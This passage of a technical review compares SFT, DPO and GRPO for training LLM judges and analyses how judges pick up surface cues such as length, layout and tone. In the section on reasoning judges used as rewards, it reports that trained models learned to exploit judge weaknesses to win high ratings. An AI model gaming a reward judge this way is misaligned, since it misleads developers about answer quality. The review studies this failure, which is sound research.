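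Atla trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each loss on two datasets. RPO had the highest average correlation with reference scores, 0.49, while SFT and DPO tied at 0.43. RPO also did best on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, with 82.0%. DPO did best on PreferenceCollection, another set of comparisons, with 98.9%. On BiGGen-Bench, which was unlike the training data, RPO beat SFT but fell slightly below the untrained model. The tie between SFT and DPO on scores fits SFR-Judge's finding that DPO added little to SFT on single ratings. But the report omits the size of the datasets and most of the individual results, and Atla was choosing a method for its own product.

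Atla had earlier trained a 70-billion-parameter judge with SFT alone. It improved on tasks that resembled its training data but did worse overall than the model it started from. Andrei attributes this to SFT raising the probability of both right and wrong judgments, which Atla also observed in its smaller models. Raising both does not by itself make a judge less accurate, and Atla did not train a 70-billion-parameter judge with DPO on the same data, so the failure could equally have come from the data.

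*Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies the SFT and DPO losses one after the other, on different examples, instead of adding them together. Its judge, RISE-Judge, starts from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which has had no instruction training. GPT-4o first judges each pair of answers in both orders. If it picks the answer labelled as better both times, the researchers treat its judgment as reliable and add it to the SFT data. They treat the other pairs as hard. For each hard pair, the SFT-trained judge writes six judgments, which the researchers sort by verdict into pairs for DPO, with a small SFT term. They also balance the data so that the better answer is the longer one half the time.

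Each stage uses about 20,000 examples. The researchers tested the stages separately on RewardBench.

| Starting model | SFT on reliable judgments | DPO on hard cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No | No | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B base | Yes | No | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No | Yes | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B base | Yes | Yes | 92.7% |

The full recipe matches the score of the largest SFR-Judge, which has more than twice as many parameters and was trained on 680,000 pairs. Adding the DPO stage to SFT raised the score by 5 points. But the 4-point gap between DPO alone and SFT alone cannot be attributed to the loss, because the two judges also trained on different examples and started from different models. Training on hard cases might help regardless of the loss. Running SFT on correct judgments of the hard cases would test this, but the researchers report no such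 run. Some "hard" cases may also have wrong labels, in which case GPT-4o's judgments were correct.

Across all these studies, combining SFT and DPO usually worked at least as well as the better of the two alone, and it never fell far behind. Its advantage over plain DPO was small for the Mistral models, about 4 points for Con-J in mathematics, and 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B in the study by Singh and colleagues. Plain DPO's results were less consistent. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B, it did worse than SFT on mathematics but clearly better on Netflix's data, even though a teacher model had written the rationales in both studies. The combination is therefore the best choice for a developer who can do only one run.

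### Similar accuracy from different features

A judge can be more accurate without having learned to look at the feature that makes one answer better. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues lengthened every preferred answer in a set of mathematics problems by appending a restatement that added no information, then trained two versions of Con-J on the result. One version wrote rationales and the other gave only verdicts. The two had similar average accuracy on ordinary test answers, but their accuracy differed sharply when the researchers split the test by length.

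| Judge | Better answer is longer | Better answer is not longer |
|---|---|---|
| Con-J with rationales | 68.0% | 58.7% |
| Con-J with verdicts only | 83.0% | 47.1% |

If both cases are equally common, the averages are 63.3% and 65.1%. The judge with the higher average does worse than a coin toss when the better answer is not the longer one, so it relies heavily on length. Both judges learned from contrasting judgments, so the loss did not prevent this reliance.

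The Con-J and SFR-Judge ablations do not break down SFT and DPO accuracy in this way. Cues may remain even in the study by Singh and colleagues, where one model wrote both answers in each pair, because a failed solution may be longer or less orderly than a correct one. The DPO judge could score higher because it checks the mathematics more carefully or because DPO teaches it such a cue more efficiently than SFT does.

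## Rewarding judges for correct verdicts

SFT and DPO train a judge on judgments that developers collected beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the judge instead writes new judgments throughout training and earns a reward when a verdict matches the label. Most developers who train judges this way use GRPO. GRPO judges have mostly beaten DPO judges trained on the same labels, though often by only a few points. Three studies found that a judge does better if it imitates a stronger model's reasoning before GRPO begins.

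### How GRPO scores a group of judgments

For each input, the judge writes a group of $G$ judgments, and a rule gives each one a reward $r_i$. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the formula as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

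Training makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a judge writes four judgments of the decimals question, where answer A is right.

| Judgment | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "0.9 is 0.90, which is more than 0.11. Better answer: A." | 1 | 0.58 |
| "Nine tenths is more than eleven hundredths. Better answer: A." | 1 | 0.58 |
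| "B is careful and clearly laid out. Better answer: B." | 0 | −1.73 |
| "A is shorter and easier to read. Better answer: A." | 1 | 0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} = 0.433$. Each correct judgment therefore has an advantage of $0.25/0.433 = 0.58$, and the wrong one has $-0.75/0.433 = -1.73$. The last judgment picks A only because A is short, but it gets the same advantage as the two that compare the numbers, because the reward depends only on the verdict.

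If all four verdicts had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the judge would learn nothing. This happens 32% of the time when the judge has a 75% chance of being right on an input, and 81% of the time when it has a 95% chance.

*MR-IQA-2* (2026), which describes training a model to rate image quality, reports that 15.75% of 20,832 groups had identical rewards throughout. *DAPO* proposes discarding such groups and sampling replacements. In the image-quality experiments, this raised the correlation with reference scores by less than 0.01 and made each pass through the data take about 40% longer, so the researchers went back to ordinary GRPO.

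### What GRPO shares with DPO

When rewards are 0 or 1, the advantages in a group add up to zero. If $p$ is the share of right judgments, the average update is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\Big[\,\overline{\nabla \log p(y^+ \mid x)} - \overline{\nabla \log p(y^- \mid x)}\,\Big]$$

The bars denote averages over the right judgments $y^+$ and the wrong ones $y^-$ in the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) therefore describes GRPO as a weighted contrastive loss on the model's own samples. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites it as a contrast over every pair of a right and a wrong output in the group. The DPO gradient contains the same difference for a single pair, and *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that GRPO and DPO differ only in the positive weight each pair receives. That proof ignores clipping, which GRPO uses to limit how far one round of updates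 can move a token's probability.

GRPO therefore also cancels the updates to words that right and wrong judgments share at the start. However, the updates cancel exactly only if the judgments have the same length. The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each judgment, so each token in a long judgment gets a smaller update. *DAPO* points out that this penalizes long, poor outputs too little, and gives every token equal weight instead.

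The methods also differ in how strongly they update the judge on each input. For a judge that writes only a verdict, the difference in brackets is the gradient of $z$, the log-odds of the right verdict. With large groups, GRPO then pushes $z$ up with strength $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The table compares this strength with the initial strengths of SFT and DPO, using $\eta = 0.1$ for DPO.

| Starting probability of the right verdict | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
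|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Unlike the other two methods, GRPO changes the judge most on inputs where the judge is undecided. If the judge is nearly always wrong about an input, most small groups of sampled judgments contain no correct one and so provide no training signal. A labelled example to copy helps most in this case.

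### What fresh samples change

A rejected judgment in a DPO dataset stays there even after the judge has stopped making that mistake, and the loss keeps penalizing it. Under GRPO, a mistake disappears from training once the judge stops making it, and a new mistake becomes a negative example soon after it first appears. GRPO also needs only labels, not text from a teacher. Its main drawback is that the judge has to generate judgments throughout training.

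The rest of the group also affects how much a pair counts. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) illustrates this with two outputs with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. If they are the only outputs in the group, their advantages differ by 2.0. If the group also contains outputs with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2, the difference falls to about 0.9. In DPO, other judgments of the same input don't affect a pair's margin.

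### Reward and imitation in JudgeLRM

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, used GRPO to train judges on the 100,000 JudgeLM examples, in which GPT-4 had scored two answers. Their judges reason first and then give each answer a score from 1 to 10. The reward has four parts:

| Part of the reward | Value |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 if correct, down to −1 for severe errors |
| Winner | 2 if the scores favour the same answer as GPT-4's, otherwise −1.5 |
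| Closeness | 1 if both scores match GPT-4's; 0.6 if the winner is right and the scores are off by at most 2 in total |
| Gap | 0.2 if the winner is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's |

Suppose GPT-4 scored two answers 8 and 4. A judge that gives the same scores earns a reward of 4.2, one that gives 7 and 4 earns 3.6, and one that gives 4 and 8 earns −0.5. Judgments that pick the right winner can therefore earn different rewards, so a group of them can still provide a training signal. Removing the closeness and gap rewards lowered the larger judge's F1 score on human labels from 75.1 to 70.4.

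The researchers also trained the same two Qwen2.5 models on the same data with SFT.

| Judge | GPT-4 labels: agreement | GPT-4 labels: F1 | Human labels: agreement | Human labels: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 72.3% | 71.2 | 68.5% | 51.6 |
| 3B, SFT | 83.6% | 75.1 | 70.6% | 66.1 |
| 3B, GRPO | 83.7% | 84.6 | 77.7% | 72.1 |
| 7B, untrained | 76.9% | 78.3 | 64.0% | 59.8 |
| 7B, SFT | 82.0% | 83.1 | 73.6% | 68.0 |
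| 7B, GRPO | 83.7% | 84.7 | 78.3% | 75.1 |

The SFT and GRPO judges agreed with GPT-4, the source of the training labels, almost equally well. On PandaLM's human labels, the GRPO judges did 5 to 7 points better, which suggests that they learned something more general than GPT-4's preferences. But some of the gap may come from the output format, since the GRPO judges reason before they score, while the SFT judges score first and explain afterwards.

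Chen and colleagues then looked at whether SFT helps less when judging takes more reasoning. They split PandaLM's test into five domains and had each case rated from 1 to 10 for the reasoning it required. Cases rated 5 or higher counted as needing reasoning. The table shows the gains in F1 points for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Domain | Cases needing reasoning | Gain from SFT | Further gain from GRPO instead of SFT |
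|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 6.7% | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Social and professional networking | 11.5% | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| Search | 18.5% | 14.1 | 2.3 |
| Everyday tasks | 24.2% | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | 5.6 | 4.5 |

SFT's gain in a domain tended to be about 4 points smaller for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of cases that needed reasoning. With only five domains, a trend this strong would appear by chance about one time in six. The last column is better evidence, because GRPO's advantage over SFT grows steadily with the need for reasoning. SFT did just as well as GRPO where judging rarely takes reasoning, as with office software.

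The ratings themselves are questionable. One of the paper's two examples concerns two proposed solutions to $x^3 - 4x^2 + 6x - 24 = 0$, 2 and 0. The case received a 3 for reasoning because 2 was said to be correct. Neither is correct, since the only real solution is 4.

### Fresh samples against stored pairs

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of GRPO and DPO for judges. It reuses the 22,000 answer pairs used to train EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained with two rounds of DPO. About 17,000 of the pairs answer ordinary chat requests. A model produced the worse answer in each of these by writing an altered version of the request and answering that instead. The other 5,000 pair a correct solution to a mathematics problem with a wrong one. During training, the judge receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

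| Benchmark | 8B: untrained | 8B: DPO | 8B: GRPO | 70B: untrained | 70B: DPO | 70B: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 56.4 | 55.5 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 54.7 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
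| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

GRPO beat DPO in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was the larger judge on RewardBench, where DPO was slightly ahead. The smaller judge gained 3 to 12 points from the switch to GRPO, while the larger one gained at most 4. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges can detect subtle errors despite differences in style, GRPO's advantage was 5 points for the smaller judge and less than 1 for the larger.

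Some of these gaps may be noise. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried giving wrong verdicts a negative reward instead of 0. This makes no difference in the standard GRPO formula, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel any shift or rescaling of the rewards. Rewards of 1, 1, −1 and 1 still give advantages of 0.58 for the correct verdicts and −1.73 for the wrong one. But the 8-billion-parameter judge's score fell from 48.3 to 42.0 on FollowBenchEval, which has only 205 pairs, and rose from 42.0 to 44.9 on JudgeBench. If the researchers used the standard formula and nearly all verdicts were readable, these changes reflect chance differences between runs. GRPO's 3-point lead over DPO on FollowBenchEval could also be due to chance.

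The smaller GRPO judge was also more sensitive than the DPO judge to the order of the answers. On PPE Correctness, swapping the answers changed 36.8% of its verdicts, against 25.7% for the DPO judge. Its accuracy was 6 points higher than the DPO judge's in a single order, but only 2 points higher when a verdict had to be right in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues then changed the training so that a judgment earned a reward of 1 only if the judge was right in both orders. This cut the share of changed verdicts to 28.7% and raised the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%.

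They also trained a version of J1 that scores each answer on its own from 0 to 10. Both judgments earn a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score. The label thus contrasts two responses, as it does for a scalar reward model, while GRPO contrasts the judgments in each group. The 8-billion-parameter version ranked 53.8% of the PPE Correctness pairs correctly and gave equal scores to 9.4%.

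Whitehouse and colleagues count this as a clear win over the 43.9% of the pairwise judge. But a pairwise judge guessing at random would get only 25%, while a single-answer judge giving random scores without ties would get 50%. If half the ties count as correct, the single-answer judge reaches 58.5%, about the same as the pairwise judge in either order alone. Scoring answers separately removes the effect of order but does not seem to make the judge better at recognising the right answer.

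### Offline and online training in Think-J

*Think-J* (Huang et al.) compared the two approaches within a single project and found a smaller gap. Each judge first learned to imitate 707 judgments, with reasoning, written by DeepSeek-R1. The offline version then used DPO and an SFT term to learn from pairs of judgments with opposite verdicts. The judge wrote one judgment in each pair, and a second model, told which verdict to defend, wrote the other. The online version used GRPO, with rewards for the right verdict, the right format and the strength of the preference. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, a set of human preferences.

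| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 77.4% |
| SFT on the 707 judgments only | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| SFT on right judgments with reasoning | 74.8% | 79.8% |
| SFT on bare verdicts | 54.6% | 83.5% |
| DPO without the SFT term | 81.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO with the SFT term | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| GRPO | 84.1% | 85.3% |

GRPO beat the full offline method by 0.9 and 2.0 points. With Qwen, SFT on verdicts alone slightly beat DPO, but with Llama it made the judge worse than before training. The Qwen figure for SFT with reasoning is doubtful because the paper prints the same five scores for it and for PPO, another reinforcement learning method.

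Repeating the offline procedure is a middle ground between training on stored pairs and training on fresh samples, because each round uses the updated judge to make new pairs. Over three rounds with Llama-3-8B, accuracy stayed at 83.2% on HelpSteer2 and rose from 77.3% to 78.9% on a second dataset, HH-RLHF. Training on the judge's fresh mistakes may matter less than J1's results suggest, at least when those mistakes come in only three batches.

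The 707 imitated judgments made more difference than the choice between the offline and online methods. Without them, Llama-3-8B reached 79.1% offline and 80.8% online. Adding them raised the offline score by 4.1 points and the online score by 3.3, because even a small amount of imitation gave both methods better reasoning to select from.

### Imitation before reinforcement learning

De Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested this order of training on medical tasks. They trained three judges from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one with SFT, one with GRPO and one with SFT followed by GRPO. The SFT data were about 48,000 judgments by Claude Opus 4.6 whose verdicts matched the labels. GRPO used about 27,000 answer pairs, with five judgments per input and J1's reward of 1 or 0.

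The researchers made the pairs by introducing errors into correct answers, so every label follows from a known solution. PICO involves extracting the patients, treatments and outcomes from descriptions of clinical trials, and MedCalc involves clinical calculations. The other three tasks are multiple-choice questions.

| Measure | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICO (187 pairs) | 84% | 88% | 78% | 94% |
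| MedCalc (839) | 65% | 71% | 57% | 75% |
| MedBullets (308) | 69% | 72% | 63% | 73% |
| MedQA (1,273) | 79% | 82% | 71% | 78% |
| PubMedQA (500) | 79% | 83% | 74% | 84% |
| Average of the five tasks | 75% | 79% | 69% | 81% |
| PICO and MedCalc, hardest pairs | 62% | 65% | 54% | 69% |
| PICO and MedCalc, medium pairs | 72% | 79% | 63% | 83% |
| PICO and MedCalc, easiest pairs | 79% | 86% | 72% | 90% |
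| Gap between right in any and right in all of three runs | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Share of errors with no readable verdict | 2.3% | 2.8% | 3.6% | 1.6% |

SFT followed by GRPO has the best average of the trained judges, but its lead over SFT alone comes mostly from PICO and MedCalc. SFT alone scores 4 points higher on MedQA, where adding GRPO left the judge slightly worse than the untrained model, and 1 point higher on average across the multiple-choice tasks. The overall average counts all five tasks equally, although MedQA has almost seven times as many pairs as PICO. If every pair counts equally, both judges score about 78.6%, so GRPO after SFT helped on structured answers that could be partly right but not overall. Untrained frontier models averaged 87% to 89%.

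GRPO alone made the judge worse on every task. De Oliveira and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs the medical knowledge that SFT supplies first. A lack of knowledge could explain a small gain, but it doesn't easily explain a loss, because GRPO rewarded correct verdicts, which are also what the test measures. GRPO probably also had enough groups with both right and wrong verdicts to learn from. If the judge is right 75% of the time on an input, 76% of groups of five judgments will include both. J1 used the same starting model, algorithm and reward, and improved on every benchmark. The training run may have been unstable or badly tuned, so the comparison is weak evidence about what GRPO can do without SFT.

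### Judges that imitate reasoning, used as rewards

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to reproduce the scores of a larger one, gpt-oss-120b. They then used the small judges to train other models, and had gpt-oss-120b rate the results from 0 to 9.

The non-reasoning judges learned with SFT to output only a score. The reasoning judges first imitated gpt-oss-120b's full reasoning and score, then trained with GRPO. For a reference score $s$ and a predicted score $\hat{s}$, the GRPO reward was

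$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

and an invalid score earned −1. A judge that writes 5 when the reference is 7 earns 0.95, and one that writes 0 earns 0.40. The researchers found that GRPO mainly improved the format. After SFT alone, 5% to 10% of judgments never ended, repeated themselves or were otherwise malformed, and GRPO cut this to less than 1%. Most of what these judges knew about quality therefore came from imitation.

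The judge used to train each model eventually gave it a nearly perfect score. The last column of the table shows whether gpt-oss-120b also rated the models highly by the end. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Size | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | High final ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on scores | 14B | 87.8 | No |
| SFT on scores, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 14B | 89.7 | No |
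| GRPO only | 4B | 85.1 | No |
| GRPO only | 8B | 86.0 | No |
| SFT on reasoning, then GRPO | 4B | 85.9 | Yes |
| SFT on reasoning, then GRPO | 8B | 89.3 | Yes |

With the non-reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's ratings rose early in training and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Judges trained with GRPO alone failed in the same way even though they wrote out their reasoning before scoring, so reasoning was not enough.

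How often a judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b did not predict whether it would succeed. The 4-billion-parameter judge that had imitated reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b no more often than the 8-billion-parameter judge trained with GRPO alone, and less often than either 14-billion-parameter judge. Yet among these judges, only the 4-billion-parameter one produced models that kept high ratings. This supports imitating how a stronger judge reaches its scores as well as the scores themselves. The models also learned to exploit weaknesses in the judges, so high ratings did not necessarily mean good answers. Because gpt-oss-120b both supplied the reasoning and rated the results, the experiment shows that imitation passed on more of gpt-oss-120b's standards, but not whether those standards were sound.

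Training on longer reasoning also helped. Liu and colleagues trained three 8-billion-parameter judges on reasoning that averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Their agreement was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3 respectively, and gpt-oss-120b gave higher ratings to models trained by the judges that reasoned longer. The third judge was the most accurate even though dilution should have hurt it most, since the score makes up a tiny share of the SFT loss after 982 tokens of reasoning. The longer reasoning probably helped because it contained the steps that determine the score.

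## How surface cues enter a judge and how strongly judges follow them

SFT, DPO, GRPO and the Bradley-Terry loss all reward a judge for predicting the labels, whatever it bases its predictions on. If a surface cue helps predict the labels, following it lowers the loss, whether the judge learns by imitation or by contrast. Judges can also inherit a reliance on cues from their starting models and teachers. In tests published in 2026, strong general-purpose judges followed most cues less than older fine-tuned judges did, but emotional tone still changed many of their verdicts.

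### When a biased judge predicts the labels best

Suppose a judge has two clues to which of two answers people preferred. One is its own estimate of quality, which matches the label 75% of the time. The other is length, since the longer answer carries the label in 70% of pairs. Suppose too that either answer is equally likely to be the preferred one, and that the judge misjudges quality just as often when the preferred answer is the longer one as when it is the shorter. The best way to combine two such clues is to add their log-odds, the logarithm of how often a clue is right divided by how often it is wrong:

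$$\log\frac{0.75}{0.25} = 1.10, \qquad \log\frac{0.70}{0.30} = 0.85$$

If both clues favour answer A, the total is 1.95, and A carries the label 87.5% of the time. If quality favours A and length favours B, the total is $1.10 - 0.85 = 0.25$. A is still the better guess, but it carries the label only 56% of the time. If the longer answer instead carries the label in 80% of pairs, the log-odds of length rise to 1.39, the total falls to −0.29, and B, the longer answer, becomes the better guess.

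| How often the longer answer carries the label | Best guess when the clues conflict | Accuracy on these labels | Accuracy where length tells nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | The better-looking solution | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | The longer answer | 80% | 50% |

In the second row, a judge that always picks the longer answer predicts the labels best. It scores 5 points higher than a judge that relies on quality alone, and it would also lead on a test set drawn from the same data. But on answers whose length is unrelated to quality, it does no better than chance.

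All the losses lead to this judge. The SFT loss on a bare verdict and the Bradley-Terry loss are lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true label frequencies. Under GRPO, a judge earns the most reward by always choosing the answer more likely to be labeled better. DPO on bare verdicts also moves an undecided judge toward that answer.

The weaker cue also does harm, even though it never reverses a verdict in this example. In a scalar reward model, the gap between two answers' scores is the log-odds that the higher-scoring answer wins. A longer answer therefore scores 0.85 more than an equally good shorter one, and a model trained on these rewards learns to write longer answers.

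A real judge's confidence varies from pair to pair. If it assigns a 95% probability to A being better, the log-odds are 2.94, and even the stronger length cue is too weak to reverse the verdict. At 60%, the log-odds are only 0.41, and the weaker cue is enough to reverse it. Cues should therefore mostly change verdicts on pairs where the judge's probability is near 50%.

### How well cues predict real labels

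Length usually predicts real labels less well than in this example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the longer answer was preferred in three datasets, then trained a scalar reward model on each, starting from Llama-7B. The table's last column gives the correlation between length and score among eight answers to the same request.

| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Log-odds of length | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score and length |
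|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: open questions, human labels | 55.7% | 0.23 | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack: technical questions, upvotes | 59.6% | 0.39 | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD: dialogues, synthetic labels | 63.1% | 0.54 | 80% | 0.67 |

The scores follow length much more closely than one would expect from the log-odds. One reason is that a judge can weigh length only against the quality it can detect. On WebGPT, the reward model was right just 61.5% of the time, so it had probably learned little about quality. Singhal and colleagues also tracked the score gap for each training pair. Most gaps stayed near zero, and the large ones mostly favoured the longer answer. When the model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher. Length is easy to learn, so it can dominate a reward model's scores even when it is a poor predictor of the labels.

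Correcting the length imbalance did not always eliminate the bias. When the researchers discarded pairs until the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter, the correlation between length and score nearly disappeared on WebGPT and Stack, but on RLCD it only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. Accuracy dropped by 7 to 9 points on all three, perhaps partly because less data remained.

The effect on models trained with these rewards was large. On WebGPT, longer answers accounted for 98% of the rise in reward during reinforcement learning. Training with a formula based only on length, instead of the reward model, produced answers that won 56% of comparisons against the starting model's, close to the 58% achieved with the real reward model. However, language models judged these comparisons and may themselves have favoured longer answers.

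In other datasets, the length gap between preferred and rejected answers varies. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that preferred answers were generally longer across 14 common preference datasets. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred and rejected answers have nearly the same average length, at 956 and 940 characters. Length can also be a legitimate sign of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two ways of weakening a reward model's reliance on length lowered its overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on requests where people wanted the longer answer.

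Layout can be a stronger cue than length. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which many open reward models train on. People had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer contained a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. The researchers then tested reward models and general-purpose judges on pairs rewritten to differ mainly in one feature, and report that the models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time.

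That greatly exaggerates the 65.5%, but a perfect predictor of the labels would exaggerate it even more. If two answers differ only in layout and people choose the list 65.5% of the time, the best guess is the list every time. A cue with a slight advantage in the data can therefore decide every verdict on pairs that are otherwise equal. Human raters also mostly liked the structured versions. The preferences for jargon and vague claims are harder to defend, because the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs.

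### Cues from teachers and starting models

General-purpose models follow surface cues even before anyone trains them as judges. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered a model's answers and had GPT-4o mini compare them with a fixed baseline model's answers. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. Some of the difference may be because the tone affected every sentence, while the error affected only one. But making the answers more concise, with instructions to keep every factual claim, also lowered the score by 63%.

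A judge that imitates another model also copies its preferences. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed 66% of its correct verdicts when the worse answer was padded and the better one trimmed. GPT-3.5 also wrote the training judgments for PandaLM. When every label comes from a teacher like this, the labels favor the longer answer more often than it is actually better, and the judge learns to favor length to the same degree.

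Checking the teacher's verdicts against independent labels catches judgments where a surface cue led to the wrong answer, but misses those where the cue happened to favour the right one.

### Cues planted in Con-J's training data

Ye and colleagues planted cues in training data on purpose, to see how much different judges would absorb. They used mathematics problems in which the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong, so correctness decided every label. In a share γ of the training pairs, they then used GPT-4o to add one of two cues:

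- **Format:** GPT-4o rewrote the correct answer in everyday language and the wrong one in formal mathematical language.
- **Verbosity:** GPT-4o summarized the correct answer as a numbered list, and the researchers attached the summary to the end of that answer. This cue adds a list as well as length, so its effect may not come from length alone.

They trained three judges at several values of γ: Con-J, a version of Con-J that writes only verdicts, and a scalar reward model. They then tested the judges on unmodified answers and on answers with the cue reversed, for example with the summary attached to the wrong answer.

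With the cues reversed, Con-J did better than the scalar model. It also did significantly better than the version without rationales once γ exceeded 0.2 for format and 0.33 for verbosity. The two versions of Con-J had similar average accuracy on unmodified answers, but the one without rationales relied much more on length. In the earlier test where every training pair had the verbosity cue (γ = 1), its accuracy was 36 points higher when the correct answer was the longer one, compared with 9 points for the version with rationales. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also splits its tests by which answer is longer, because a length-biased judge scores well on pairs with a longer preferred answer without having to assess them.

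At γ = 1, every judge was right on more than 99% of the biased training pairs. Correctness and the cue both predicted those labels perfectly, so a judge could fit the labels by following either one. What it learned depended on which was easier to detect and on what its starting model already did.

Ye and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the benefit of rationales. For an input $x$, a rationale $r$ and a verdict $v$, a judge that writes its rationale first has

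$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_r P(v \mid r, x)\,P(r \mid x)$$

They argue that the bias in the data is spread over the two factors, which weakens its effect on the verdict. The equation does not show that rationales reduce bias, because it holds for every judge, including one that calls any long answer "more thorough" and then picks it.

Their data suggest a better explanation, which is that Con-J keeps more of its starting model's judgment. The researchers put a format cue in a third of the training pairs, reversed it in the test, and looked at the cases where Con-J and the scalar model differed. The starting model was right on 85.6% of the cases where Con-J did better and 49.8% of those where it did worse. Con-J also learned something useful from the biased data, since it beat the starting model on unmodified answers for γ up to 0.67.

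The comparison with the scalar model is harder to interpret than the comparison between the two versions of Con-J, because the scalar model has a new output layer and its learning rate in the main experiments was 18 times higher. If Ye and colleagues kept those settings, the scalar model may have learned the cue more strongly because its weights moved further from their starting values.

All three judges in the experiment learned from contrast, two from pairs of judgments and the scalar model from pairs of answers. Without a judge trained by imitation, we cannot tell whether one trained with SFT would have picked up more of the cue than one trained with DPO. Imitation can teach a cue, though. Xu and Gao's imitation-trained judges learned to locate errors by where an agent's written reasoning stopped.

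### The bias sensitivity rate

Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the BSR to compare judges that already exist. Let $y_i$ be the correct verdict on pair $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the judge's verdict on the original pair and $\hat{y}_i^{\,c}$ its verdict on the same pair with a surface cue. Then

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{I}\big[\hat{y}_i = y_i \text{ and } \hat{y}_i^{\,c} \neq y_i\big]}{\sum_i \mathbb{I}\big[\hat{y}_i = y_i\big]}$$

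If a judge is right on 80 of 100 pairs and 12 of those verdicts become wrong, its BSR is 15%. The measure excludes pairs the judge got wrong from the start, which keeps out many judgment errors.

Chance still affects the BSR, since a judge that chose at random would score 50% without following any cue. The BSR also ignores verdicts that change from wrong to right. If a cue favours the worse answer, such changes come either from chance or from a judge that tends to choose against the cue. The net loss of accuracy is therefore a useful second measure, because it counts changes in both directions.

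### A survey of existing judges

Zhou and colleagues applied the BSR to 18 judges in JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark with 12 kinds of cue. They started from pairs of answers that people had compared. For seven cues, including length, citations, attractive formatting and a confident tone, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, strengthening the cue in the worse one and weakening it in the better one. For two more, the researchers added a remark about the writer's gender or race to the better answer. The other three cues leave the answers unchanged: a claim that most people prefer the worse answer, a phrase placed between the answers that suggests second thoughts, and a change of order.

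Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the rewritten answers again, and the researchers dropped any pair on which its choice no longer matched the human label. This filter removes rewrites that changed which answer was better, but also those in which the cue led Gemini to pick the worse answer. The benchmark may therefore understate the bias of other strong judges. After the filtering, two doctoral students checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and found the intended cue in 95% and the original order of quality intact in 97%.

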